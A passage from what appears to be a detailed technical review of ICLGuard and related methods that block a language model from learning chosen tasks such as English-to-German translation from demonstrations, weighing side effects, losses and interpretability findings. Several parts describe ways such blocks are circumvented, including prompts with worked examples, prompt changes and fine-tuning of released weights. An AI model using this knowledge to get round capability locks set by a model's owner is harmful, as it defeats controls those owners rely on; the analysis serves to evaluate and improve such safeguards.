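Reading twenty outputs would settle most of this. Counting how many are in German, and how many copy the English, would settle more. A third check could borrow a measure from Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, who study which parts of a model matter for translation. They take a fixed reference translation *r* and compare its probability after the English sentence it translates with its probability after an unrelated sentence:

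$$M = \log P(r \mid \text{matching source}) - \log P(r \mid \text{other source})$$

A high *M* means that the model uses the English when it predicts the German. If ICLGuard only lowers the probability of the opening token, it should do so after both sentences, so the effect would largely cancel and *M* would stay high. An *M* near 0 would mean that the guarded model no longer connects the two languages in this kind of prompt. An owner can compute *M* without generating any text.

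### Whether the guarded model still translates on request

The most important missing number is the guarded model's score with the instruction and no demonstrations. ICLGuard's third requirement, unchanged behaviour on ordinary prompts, implies a score near 7.17. Anyone who asks for a translation without demonstrations would then still get about two-fifths of the BLEU that demonstrations used to give. A score near 1 would mean the adapter had damaged translation in general. Some owners would welcome that, but it would break the third requirement and make the intact English perplexities a poor measure of the adapter's side effects.

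Testing a prompt with both the instruction and the 16 demonstrations would also be informative. In the bare template, only the demonstrations indicate that the user wants German. A model that had merely stopped responding to them would have just an English sentence followed by "Output:" to work from, so a BLEU near 1 is roughly what one would expect. With the instruction added, the same model should score about 7. A score near 1 would suggest that the German examples trigger active suppression, while a score near 18 would mean that one added sentence defeats the block.

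Examples improved translation unusually much in this experiment. LLaMA-13B had no training in following instructions, so its score of 7.17 without examples may reflect a failure to follow the request as much as weak German. Examples made much less difference in GPT-3, and Brinton and colleagues note that language models have since overtaken strong purpose-built translation systems. An owner gains less from blocking only translation with examples as the model gets better at translating without them.

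### Why translation may be an easy task to isolate

When Si and colleagues blocked financial sentiment in the same model, accuracy on film reviews fell by 13 points. Blocking translation caused no measurable drop in that accuracy. This difference may have a simpler explanation than ICLGuard working with fewer side effects on generative tasks, though no experiment has tested that explanation.

The financial and film-review sentiment tasks both use the answers "positive" and "negative". Blocking the financial task trains the model away from these words after a run of labelled sentences, even though a user sorting film reviews needs them. The German words that open a translation are never the right answer to any of the four classification tests, so suppressing them does not hurt performance on those tests.

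The prompts also differ in language and format. A translation prompt contains 16 German sentences and the word "Output:" after each English one, while the classification prompts are in English and use "Label:". An adapter needs only one of these differences to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. If it relied on "Output:", it would also block any other few-shot task in that template and miss translation prompts that used "German:" instead. If it relied on the German text, it might also block German summaries or French-to-German translation. The reported tests can't separate these possibilities, because every prompt that should have kept working lacked both "Output:" and German text.

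Brinton and colleagues give a reason to doubt that translation is separate from a model's other abilities. They hypothesize that a language model translates with the same machinery it uses for text in one language, by reading the source sentence into an internal representation that doesn't depend on the language and then writing the target sentence from it. They measured BLEU for many language pairs in two models with 8 billion weights each, Llama-3.1 and Aya-23. One number for each source language plus one for each target language accounted for 93% of the variation in Llama's scores and 88% in Aya's, which leaves little variation for skills specific to a pair such as English and German to explain. They also found that the attention heads that contributed most to correct translations, which are small units that move information between tokens, strongly affected whether the model wrote grammatical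 text in a single language.

If this holds for LLaMA-13B as well, an adapter could hardly destroy the translation skill without harming other language abilities. English was unharmed, so the adapter probably left the skill largely in place and changed how the model responds to this kind of prompt. It may instead have damaged the model's ability to write German, which none of the tests would have detected. Brinton and colleagues found that the target language affects BLEU much more than the source language does (the variance was 9.3 times as large for Llama and 3.9 times as large for Aya), so such damage would lower the scores for translation into German from any language.

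### The other untested cases

Si and colleagues did not test whether the guarded model could still perform other generative tasks from demonstrations, such as summarising an article, answering a question in full sentences or writing code. Good classification accuracy is weak evidence that it could, because a classifier needs only one correct comparison between a few probabilities, while a summary needs many acceptable tokens in a row. If the adapter caused a harmful error at 1% of the positions where the model writes a token, a one-token label would be wrong 1% of the time, but a 60-token summary would contain at least one such error about 45% of the time.

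The training data adds to the doubt, because Si and colleagues don't say what replaced the surrogate data's random labels in the translation version. If they kept short labels, the protective data taught the adapter to leave labelling tasks alone but included no free-text tasks, and the tests then measured only labelling.

Several narrower gaps each leave a particular claim open:

| Missing test | What remains unknown |
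|---|---|
| German to English | Whether the block depends on the direction of translation. The suppressed tokens are German, so the reverse direction might work as before, unless the adapter reacts to any mix of the two languages. |
| English to French, Dutch or another language | Whether an owner can block one language pair and keep the others. |
| Text other than news | Whether the block depends on how news sentences begin. Conversation often opens with words such as "Ich" (I) or "Wie" (how), which may be rare as openings in the training data. |
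| Other models | Whether the result is peculiar to LLaMA-13B. Si and colleagues used two other model families for classification, but both mainly support English, which may be why they left them out here. |
| Other templates, or fewer demonstrations | Whether a user can restore translation by changing the prompt. Si and colleagues tried such changes only on financial sentiment. |

The tests on other languages would provide the strongest evidence of precision because those tasks are the most similar to the blocked one. English to Dutch would be an especially demanding test because its prompts have the same form and Dutch and German are closely related.

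### Later tests on generative tasks

There appears to be no published replication of the translation experiment, and no later test of blocking a generative task specifically when a model learns it from demonstrations. The nearest work is by He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, who wanted to let a company sell access to single abilities of a chatbot. They train one adapter per ability. With the adapter attached, the model answers any request for that ability with a fixed apology, and the company detaches it for customers who have paid. Two of their abilities are generative: summarising conversations and writing queries in SQL, a database language. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, were:

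| Test | No block | Summarising blocked | SQL blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| SQL | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| General knowledge | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The first two rows give ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 1 for the words an output shares with a reference, and the last two give the share of correct answers. Blocking either generative task left the other intact, a comparison the ICLGuard experiment did not include. This result suggests that a small adapter can block one generative task without impairing another, at least when the two differ as much as SQL and summaries do.

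He and colleagues also tried to break their blocks by putting worked examples of the blocked task into the prompt. On this model the examples never got past the block for summarising, SQL or mathematics. The same kind of prompt got past an older method on 72% of summarising requests. That method fine-tunes the whole model to refuse unless the prompt contains a password. He and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the reply contained no refusal wording such as "sorry", and did not check the quality of the answers.

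The adapter makes the model refuse the task however the user requests it, so the experiment doesn't show whether one can block learning from examples without also blocking direct requests. The experiment also assumes that users reach the model only through the company's servers. He et al. acknowledge that people with access to the weights can undo earlier locks of this kind by fine-tuning.

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) address models whose weights are published. They trained models of 180 million and 650 million weights that work in two arrangements. Anyone can run the public arrangement. A secret key swaps the positions of about 5% of the weights to produce the other, which has further abilities. They trained the keyed arrangement of the larger model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. Its predictions of Spanish text steadily improved,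 while the public arrangement did not improve at Spanish or get worse at English.

This method protects a whole language, a broader goal than ICLGuard's, but it works by never teaching the public arrangement Spanish. The owner of a model that already knows German can't use it, because both arrangements have to be trained together from the start. El Feghali and colleagues measured how well the models predicted Spanish text, followed instructions and recalled invented biographies, but not whether they could learn a task from examples in the prompt.

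## Keeping classification and other abilities intact

Blocking translation left LLaMA-13B's classification scores intact, but when Si and colleagues blocked a classification task instead, performance on other classification tasks often dropped. Their experiments are much more informative about what causes this damage and what reduces it.

Keeping an adapter small does little to protect a model's other abilities, so any protection has to come from the training objective. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes adapters trained to help small models plan with software tools. A rank-8 adapter, the same rank as in ICLGuard, lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma on 100 general multiple-choice questions from 84% to 69%. A rank-32 adapter lowered it to 67%. With that adapter, the model missed 21 questions it had answered correctly before and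 correctly answered 4 it had missed.

### What each loss repairs

In the main experiment the target is financial sentiment (FP). The other tasks, which should survive, are film-review sentiment (SST-2), question type (TREC) and news topic (AGnews). Si and colleagues trained versions with different combinations of the disable loss, which blocks the target, the maintenance loss, which preserves other in-context learning, and the utility loss, which preserves ordinary text prediction. Accuracy from 16 demonstrations was:

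| Losses used | FP (target) | SST-2 | TREC | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80% | 93% | 70% | 90% |
| Disable | 28% | 59% | 32% | 23% |
| Disable and maintenance | 31% | 44% | 61% | 61% |
| Disable and utility | 30% | 61% | 17% | 20% |
| All three | 31% | 80% | 68% | 82% |
| Guessing among the labels | 33% | 50% | 17% | 25% |

Every version blocks the target task. Training with the disable loss alone also lowers scores on the other tasks by 34, 38 and 67 points. This loss uses only financial prompts, so an adapter can minimize it just as well by impairing the model on every prompt that consists of labelled sentences.

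The maintenance loss adds prompts in the same format on which the model must still perform well. It reduces the accuracy drop on TREC from 38 points to 9 and on AGnews from 67 to 29. However, the drop on SST-2 grows from 34 points to 49, and accuracy on that task fluctuates during training. Si and colleagues conclude that the disable and maintenance losses conflict.

The utility loss also limits changes in perplexity on plain text. With the disable loss alone, perplexity rose from 11 to 60 on AGnews and from 28 to 60 on the Lambada stories. On SST-2 it fell by 198, which is also a failure, since the model's predictions should stay unchanged. A flatter distribution could cause both effects, because it lowers the probability of tokens the model predicted well and raises the probability of some it had rated very unlikely. Adding the utility loss reduced the change to 2.2 on SST-2 and to less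 than 0.04 on the other datasets.

But training with the disable and utility losses together leaves accuracy on TREC and AGnews at about the level of guessing. The utility loss compares hidden states only on plain text, so an adapter can keep it low by changing hidden states only when the prompt contains demonstrations, which ruins other few-shot tasks.

Adding the utility loss to the other two raises SST-2 from 44% to 80% and AGnews from 61% to 82%. It is harder to explain why it helps so much when the maintenance loss is already present. Perhaps the maintenance loss rules out adapters that react to any demonstrations, and the utility loss rules out adapters that change how the model reads sentences in general. The remaining adapters would have to react to something more specific to the financial prompts. No experiment tests this explanation.

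Training time might also matter, since TREC accuracy fell early and then recovered. Park, Zhang and Tanaka's *New News* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on invented news items. As the models learned an item, they often became worse at answering questions about it when the item was in the prompt, and longer training often restored this ability. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the recovery in ICLGuard, because TREC accuracy was still 38 points down at the end when Si and colleagues used only the disable loss.

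### Wrong labels and preference training

A simpler method is supervised fine-tuning on random wrong labels. Si and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy on the target to 21%, but it also lowered accuracy on AGnews to 26%. Accuracy on SST-2 held up fairly well at 82%. Perplexity rose by hundreds on three datasets and became infinite on TREC and Lambada. Perplexity can become infinite when the computer rounds a single token's probability to zero, so an infinite value doesn't mean that every prediction failed.

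Si and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They used a random wrong label as the preferred answer $y_w$ and the correct label as the rejected answer $y_l$. For a prompt *z*, the standard DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\phi(y_w \mid z)}{P(y_w \mid z)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\phi(y_l \mid z)}{P(y_l \mid z)}\right)$$

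where *P* is the original model, $P_\phi$ is the model in training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength. Training raises the wrong label relative to the correct one and puts no direct pressure on the rest of the vocabulary. This may be why DPO mostly spared perplexity, which changed by about 0.5 or less on four datasets and rose by 19, or 5%, on SST-2. Few-shot accuracy fared much worse:

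| Method | FP (target) | SST-2 | TREC | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLGuard | 31% | 80% | 68% | 82% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21% | 82% | 59% | 26% |
| DPO | 3% | 41% | 43% | 22% |

With three labels, an accuracy of 3% on the target is a worse block than 31%. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, so a model that is right only 3% of the time must still be detecting the correct label and avoiding it. A user who discards the model's answer and guesses between the other two labels would be right 48.5% of the time.

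An owner who checked only perplexity would have approved the DPO model, because Si and colleagues measure perplexity on plain sentences and the damage appears after demonstrations. Measuring it on whole few-shot prompts would hardly help, because perplexity averages the loss over all tokens. Suppose a prompt has 500 tokens, and training lowers the probability of the correct final label from 0.80 to 0.01. The average loss per token rises by ln(80)/500 ≈ 0.009, which raises perplexity by only 0.9%, even though the answer is now almost certainly wrong.

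Other narrow measures have the same weakness. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on new knowledge lowered models' scores on a test of following instructions by about 8 to 15 points, while scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, barely changed. The skills that had improved most during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, also tended to decline most, with a correlation of about 0.9. LLaMA-13B never went through post-training, so ICLGuard's results don't show whether a present-day assistant's ability to follow instructions would survive.

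The comparison with supervised fine-tuning and DPO also favours ICLGuard. Neither alternative used surrogate data or a protective loss, though both could have. Si and colleagues cut the prompts for supervised fine-tuning to 400 tokens, which may be too short for 16 labelled financial sentences, and compressed the model to 4 bits per weight for at least one of the two methods. The results are good evidence that training on the target task alone can harm performance on other tasks, but much weaker evidence that ICLGuard's disable loss is better than DPO's.

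### Which tasks interfere with each other

Si and colleagues also blocked each of the four datasets in turn, with all three losses. The last four columns give the change in accuracy on the tasks that should have survived, in percentage points:

| Blocked task | Its own accuracy | FP | SST-2 | TREC | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | 80% → 31% | – | −13 | −2 | −8 |
| SST-2 | 93% → 41% | −9 | – | −2 | −2 |
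| TREC | 70% → 13% | −4 | 0 | – | −1 |
| AGnews | 90% → 21% | −18 | −1 | +1 | – |

With 100 test items per task, most of these changes could be due to chance. The losses between FP and SST-2 are less likely to be chance because they occur in both directions. Si and colleagues attribute them to the shared labels "positive" and "negative", but their appendix lists the SST-2 labels as "terrible", "good" and "neutral", which would leave only "neutral" in common with FP. Either the list contains an error or the two tasks interfere because both are about sentiment.

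Shared labels can't explain the largest loss in the table. Blocking AGnews lowered the FP score by 18 points, although the AGnews labels (World, Sports, Business and Science) do not occur in the FP set. The two datasets overlap in subject matter, since both contain news and much financial news would count as business. An adapter that reacts to business news would therefore affect both.

By the same reasoning, a block on English-to-German translation mainly endangers other translation tasks and other tasks with German answers.

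### Better data for the tasks worth keeping

An owner who knows which task the block might damage can use text from that task as surrogate data. When Si and colleagues replaced the sampled surrogate text with real SST-2 sentences, the damage to SST-2 disappeared and the block on FP became stronger. An owner who wants to block English-to-German translation could try the same with English–French or English–Dutch sentence pairs, which are easy to find.

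Without such data, the owner can choose more carefully among texts sampled from the model. Si and colleagues kept only samples that differed enough from the target data and from one another. One filter used Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens in both together, and required a score below 0.1. Two sentences of ten different words each that share two words score 2/18 ≈ 0.11 and fail, while a pair with one word in common scores 1/19 ≈ 0.05 and passes. The other filters turned each sentence into a vector, using either MiniLM, a small model for comparing sentences, or LLaMA-13B itself, and measured the angle (cosine) or straight-line distance between vectors. Changes in accuracy, again in points, were:

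| Surrogate text | FP (target) | SST-2 | TREC | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | −49 | −13 | −2 | −8 |
| Real SST-2 sentences | −62 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Few shared tokens | −50 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniLM, cosine | −66 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| MiniLM, straight-line | −65 | −9 | −1 | 0 |
| LLaMA, cosine | −49 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaMA, straight-line | −63 | −24 | −6 | −4 |

The token and MiniLM filters removed the damage to AGnews and made little difference to SST-2. The reason isn't obvious, but the filters also made the samples more varied, which may have mattered more than distance from the target. If distance were what mattered, AGnews should have gained least, because its news topics are close to financial news.

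Filtering with LLaMA's own vectors was risky. The cosine version lowered the SST-2 score by 50 points. Si and colleagues used the hidden state of each sentence's last token as its vector. That state is used to predict the next token, so it may depend more on how a sentence ends than on what it is about. Such a large difference from changing the distance measure is also a reason not to trust any single run. It would be safer for an owner to train several adapters and test each one.

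The stronger blocks in the table need the same caution as DPO's 3%. A fall of 65 points leaves FP accuracy at 15%, well below chance. The block is sound if the model now gives the same answer every time and that label is rare, but a user can exploit the answers if they still depend on the correct label.

Using more sets of demonstrations was simpler than filtering and worked better for SST-2 than any of the filters. ICLGuard normally builds its prompts from 40 sets. When Si and colleagues increased the number from 10 to 80, SST-2 accuracy rose from 46% to 90%, close to the original 93%, and TREC rose from 60% to its original 70%. They suggest that more sets help the adapter distinguish the two sentiment tasks. Going from 40 sets to 80 increases the number of training prompts from 4,000 to 8,000 but requires no new text. Sampling 200 or 400 surrogate texts instead of 100 strengthened the block,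 lowering FP to 17%, and helped TREC and AGnews slightly.

Blocking several tasks at once did not obviously increase the side effects. With FP and SST-2 both blocked, at 16% and 41%, TREC and AGnews lost 3 points each. Si and colleagues also blocked FP, SST-2 and AGnews together, which left only TREC for measuring side effects.

### Other models and another kind of adapter

The protection worked less well on other model families. Si and colleagues blocked FP in OPT-13B, from Meta, and Cerebras-13B, from the chip company Cerebras, and in LLaMA models of three sizes. The table gives final accuracy, with the change in brackets:

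| Model | FP (target) | SST-2 | TREC | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 51% (−26) | 92% (−3) | 77% (−3) | 85% (−4) |
| LLaMA-13B | 31% (−49) | 80% (−13) | 68% (−2) | 82% (−8) |
| LLaMA-30B | 31% (−52) | 91% (−4) | 92% (0) | 91% (0) |
| OPT-13B | 17% (−56) | 86% (−7) | 59% (+3) | 30% (−48) |
| Cerebras-13B | 31% (−24) | 81% (−8) | 40% (−1) | 37% (−40) |

The paper reports a 56-point drop for Cerebras on FP, which is impossible because the unmodified model scored only 55%. The actual drop is 24 points.

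ICLGuard was also required to preserve other in-context learning, and it failed to do so in the other two model families, where accuracy on AGnews fell by 48 and 40 points. Si and colleagues suggest that even small changes to these models affect AGnews because its low perplexity indicates that it resembles their pretraining data. Their own figures count against this explanation, since LLaMA-13B has the lowest perplexity of the three on AGnews (11, against 26 for OPT and 34 for Cerebras) and lost the least accuracy. It seems more likely that news classification is easy to disrupt in all three models and that the protective losses happened to preserve it in LLaMA. When LLaMA was trained with the disable loss alone, with supervised fine-tuning or with DPO, AGnews again lost more than any other task that should have survived.

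Measuring perplexity would also miss the drop in accuracy in the Cerebras result. AGnews accuracy fell from 77% to 37%, while no dataset's perplexity changed by more than about 0.1%.

Within the LLaMA family, the smallest model kept its other abilities but could still be used for the blocked task, while the largest was fully blocked with almost no side effects. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the results suggest that a stronger block need not do more harm to other abilities, and that settings chosen for one model size may not suit another.

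Si and colleagues also replaced LoRA with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a few vectors placed before the input. Eight vectors of about 5,000 numbers each make about 40,000 trained values, compared with roughly 10 million in the LoRA adapter. FP accuracy fell by only 28 points, to 52%, and accuracy on AGnews still fell by 21. Doubling the number of vectors to 16 made almost no difference. The vectors precede every prompt, which may make it hard for them to affect only one task.

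### Which weights to train

ICLGuard adapts the query, key and value matrices together. Lee and colleagues studied which of these matrices fine-tuning can change without harming in-context learning, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, a task is a hidden vector θ of *d* numbers. Each input *x* is a random vector with covariance matrix Σ, and the answer is

$$y = \theta^\top x + e$$

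where *e* is noise with variance σ². A prompt contains *n* solved examples and one new input. The model is a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step of ordinary attention, and it has a value matrix and a combined query–key matrix. The error is the average squared difference between prediction and answer, so the best possible error is σ².

Pretraining on many random tasks produces a layer that estimates $\theta$ from the examples. With unlimited examples, its error is $\sigma^2$. Without examples, it predicts 0, the average over all tasks, so its error is $\sigma^2 + \theta^\top \Sigma \theta$.

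Lee and colleagues then fine-tune the layer to do one task, $\theta_0$, without examples. If training can change all the weights, an optimal solution stores $\theta_0$ in the value matrix and erases the part of the query–key matrix that compares the new input with the examples. This lowers the zero-shot error to σ². But the layer averages over everything in the prompt, so with *n* examples the stored answer has a weight of only 1/(*n* + 1), and the other terms average out to zero. The prediction shrinks towards 0, and few-shot learning fails even on $\theta_0$.

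If training can change only the value matrix, the comparison with the examples survives. Without examples, the layer now predicts

$$c\,(\theta_0^\top x)(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$$

where training chooses *c*. The second factor comes from comparing the new input with itself. It varies from one input to the next, so no *c* makes every prediction right. The best value is $c = 1/(d+4)$, and the remaining error is

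$$\sigma^2 + \frac{2}{d+4}\,\theta_0^\top \Sigma \theta_0$$

With unlimited examples of any task θ, the same layer predicts

$$\left(\frac{1}{d+4}\,\theta_0 + w\,\theta\right)^\top x$$

where *w* is an entry of the value matrix that has no effect on the zero-shot error. If *w* keeps its pretrained value of 1, the prediction is slightly off, by the same amount for every task. Adding a few-shot loss on $\theta_0$ moves *w* to $(d+3)/(d+4)$, which makes the prediction exact for $\theta_0$ and less accurate for tasks that differ from it enough.

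Take *d* = 5, σ² = 0.1 and $\theta_0^\top \Sigma \theta_0 = 1$, so that *d* + 4 = 9. After value-only training, the zero-shot error is 0.1 + 2/9 ≈ 0.322 (a caption in the paper gives 3.1, evidently by mistake). The few-shot error is 0.1 + (1/9)² ≈ 0.112. With the extra few-shot loss, *w* is 8/9. On the opposite task, $-\theta_0$, the layer then uses 1/9 − 8/9 = −7/9 instead of the correct −1, so the error is 0.1 + (2/9)² ≈ 0.149.

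| Training | Zero-shot, trained task | Few-shot, trained task | Few-shot, opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| All weights | 0.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| Value matrix only | 0.322 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Value matrix, with few-shot loss | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.149 |

The few-shot columns are for an unlimited number of examples. With very few, even the pretrained layer does worse than it would by predicting 0, and in this setting it needs at least 5 to do better. Lee and colleagues also trained such layers with 20 examples per prompt, and the measured errors matched the theory.

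All of this concerns training that improves a task, so applying it to a block is an inference. The formula can be extended to blocking, though, and the result isn't encouraging for value-only adapters. Replace $\theta_0/(d+4)$ with an arbitrary vector *v*. With Σ equal to the identity matrix, the few-shot error on task θ exceeds σ² by

$$\lVert v - (1-w)\,\theta \rVert^2$$

The owner wants this number to be large for $\theta_0$ and small for other tasks. The best choice is $v = -(1-w)\,\theta_0$, which makes it $(1-w)^2 \lVert \theta + \theta_0 \rVert^2$. For tasks of length 1, that is $4(1-w)^2$ on the target and $2(1-w)^2$ on an unrelated task (one at a right angle to the target). No choice of $v$ and $w$ brings the average damage over all tasks of that length below half the damage to the target. In this simple layer, changing only the value matrix can't block one task without damaging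 others. A real model has many layers and a softmax, and may be less constrained.

Lee and colleagues also tested their theory on a real model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU. Accuracy with no demonstrations and with seven was:

| Matrices trained | Humanities, 0 | Humanities, 7 | STEM, 0 | STEM, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 70.1% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
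| Query, key and value | 69.3% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Value | 70.2% | 67.8% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Value, with few-shot loss | 69.6% | 68.4% | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Key | 66.4% | 69.1% | 70.8% | 74.1% |

The value-only adapter kept more few-shot accuracy than the adapter on all three matrices, as the theory predicts. Adding the few-shot loss hurt performance in science and mathematics. Value-only training still lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on humanities with demonstrations and by 5.5 points on STEM without them. An adapter on the key matrices alone preserved few-shot accuracy best, which the theory does not predict, but the model learned less about the humanities.

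The differences are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues report standard errors of a few tenths of a point, but these measure variation between three runs on the same questions. The test has 1,000 questions in four categories. If the categories are about equal in size, the choice of questions gives each category's accuracy a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the difference between two methods tested on the same questions a somewhat smaller one. In another test, which asked the model to judge the length of a question from seven demonstrations, value-only training led by 47.8% to 46.6%, a result Lee and colleagues call supportive but not conclusive. An owner could reasonably try adapters on different matrices, but the evidence doesn't show which to choose.

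### Which demonstrations to train on

The examples in the training prompts also affect how well a model can use examples later. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) trained four models on prompts with up to five examples, for tasks including translation from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. They applied LoRA to the query, key and value matrices, as ICLGuard does, and varied how closely the examples resembled the sentence to be translated.

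Models trained with random demonstrations gradually stopped using them. Even when a test prompt contained a near-copy of the new sentence with its correct translation, their accuracy hardly improved, and it was lower than after training without demonstrations. Models trained with the most similar demonstrations available did use them, but sometimes copied a demonstration's translation instead of translating the new sentence. When asked for a Lithuanian translation of a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials, one model returned the translation of a demonstration about the lactose in a tablet.

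Training on a mixture of prompts avoided both problems. Half the prompts had random demonstrations, a quarter had the most similar ones, and a quarter had one similar demonstration among random ones. Malu and colleagues also added a paraphrase of the new sentence, with its correct answer, to a tenth of the prompts in the first two groups. Models trained this way used relevant demonstrations and ignored irrelevant ones.

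ICLGuard's maintenance prompts are an extreme case of random demonstrations, because even their labels are random. The danger that the model learns to answer from memory is smaller than in ordinary training, since the target is the original model's full distribution and not a correct answer. An owner could still add prompts in which one demonstration closely resembles the new input, again taking the targets from the original model. This seems especially worthwhile for a generative task, since a related example can supply vocabulary and phrasing as well as the format. Malu and colleagues did not test classification or blocking, so the benefit is a guess.

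### Measuring attention instead of accuracy

It would be convenient to monitor in-context learning during training through the model's attention, without running a full set of tests. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, show how this can go wrong. They gave Llama-2-7B pairs of prompts, one with correctly labelled demonstrations and one with shuffled labels, and measured how differently the last token distributed its attention over the two. For attention distributions *p* and *q*,

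$$\lVert p - q \rVert^2 = \lVert p \rVert^2 + \lVert q \rVert^2 - 2\,p \cdot q \le 2$$

so the distance can't exceed √2 ≈ 1.414. It reaches that limit only when each distribution puts all its weight on one token and the two tokens differ.

He and Hu then fine-tuned the model to increase this distance, which rose from 0.516 to 1.413. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 37.1% to 27.9%, where guessing gives 25%. The share of cases in which a label received the most attention fell from 58% to 26%, and much of the attention moved to punctuation, formatting and the text of the demonstrations. The larger distance therefore does not show that the model had become more responsive to its demonstrations.

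It is less clear whether the model lost in-context learning. On a question-answering test, correct demonstrations gave no advantage over shuffled ones after this training, but that was also roughly true of models that He and Hu fine-tuned without the attention objective. On an easier test with arbitrary labels, the model with the inflated attention measure had the largest advantage, 35 points, compared with 31 for the original model and 19 after plain fine-tuning. It is clearer that the attention measure can almost triple while general accuracy collapses, which makes it a poor training target and an unsafe substitute for testing tasks directly.

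He and Hu also tried replacing the attention objective with a penalty for departing from the original model's output distribution, similar to ICLGuard's maintenance loss. MMLU accuracy held up at 38.3%, but it also held up, at 37.5%, under plain fine-tuning with no penalty. The experiment therefore can't show whether such a penalty repairs damage that another loss is causing at the same time, which ICLGuard's maintenance loss has to do.

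## Where the model recognises a task, and what switching that off does

ICLGuard trains an adapter to produce certain outputs but does not specify where in the network the change happens. Research on how in-context learning works suggests a more direct approach, which is to find the parts of the model that respond to demonstrations and switch them off.

### Recognising a task and carrying it out

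To follow demonstrations, a model has to recognise the task and then carry it out. In a translation prompt, it has to infer from the examples that it should translate the English sentence into German, and then produce the translation. Blocking recognition would leave the model's ability to translate intact, unlike blocking execution, which would effectively remove it.

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) divide the process a little differently for classification, following earlier work by Pan and colleagues. "Task recognition" means identifying the set of possible labels, and "task learning" means working out which label goes with which text. They found that mostly different attention heads contribute to each. In these terms, ICLGuard's altered target acts against task recognition because it lowers every label at once. It may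 leave task learning intact because it does not rank the labels.

### The layer after which the examples no longer matter

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) located recognition in translation by hiding the demonstrations partway through the network. They gave four models five English–French sentence pairs and a new sentence, marked only with "Q:" and "A:". Below a chosen layer, the model could attend to the whole prompt. From that layer on, they added a mask *m* to the attention score between the current token *i* and each earlier token *j*:

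$$q_i \cdot k_j + m_j, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j \text{ is in the demonstrations} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the vectors that the query and key matrices produce. Softmax turns a score of minus infinity into an attention weight of zero. From then on, the model could use only the information from the examples that was already in the hidden states of the new sentence.

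When the mask began in the early layers, BLEU was close to 0. In the middle layers, starting the mask slightly later raised BLEU steeply, with jumps of more than 20 points. When the mask began later still, hiding the examples barely lowered BLEU. BLEU levelled off around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B and around layers 15–20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B. For LLaMA-7B and its chat version, which have 32 layers, Sia and colleagues give layers 13–15 in one passage, but layer 14 for translation into English and layer 18 for translation into French in another. The number of examples, which they varied only in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, did not affect where BLEU levelled off.

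The models were still translating after that layer. When Sia and colleagues hid the source sentence as well, performance recovered only if the mask began at a much later layer, and in GPT-Neo and LLaMA it never fully recovered. The middle layers therefore seem to finish recognising the task, while later layers continue to carry it out.

Stopping the last twelve layers of LLaMA-7B from attending to demonstrations would therefore do almost nothing to stop the model from learning the task. To block recognition, an owner has to change earlier layers, where information about the task reaches the new sentence. Changes to later layers can still ruin a translation, for example by making German words unlikely, but they would probably also ruin it for users who ask with an instruction.

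No one appears to have published a repeat of the masking test on newer models, but work from 2026 using other methods also points to the middle layers. Brinton and colleagues found the heads that matter most for translation in layers 13–14 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and in layers 15–20 of Aya-23. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, 2026) inserted a translation signal into three models with 2–3 billion weights and found that it helped most in the middle layers. These results support the middle layers as the location, but neither study tested whether the examples stop mattering after those layers.

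### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Two kinds of attention head are the main candidates for the parts of the model that respond to demonstrations. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which makes that token more likely to come next. If "Das Haus" appears early in a text, an induction head raises the probability of "Haus" after a second "Das". A function-vector head outputs a compact representation of the task shown in the demonstrations. Researchers can sum the average outputs of these heads to get a function vector. Inserting this vector while the model processes a prompt without demonstrations can make it do the task.

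Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of attention head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To score each head on induction, they gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by the same sequence again. At each repeated token, they measured how strongly the head attended to the token that had followed it the first time.

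To score the task signal, they took prompts with ten demonstrations and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with $\bar{a}$, its average output on correct prompts. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer *y*:

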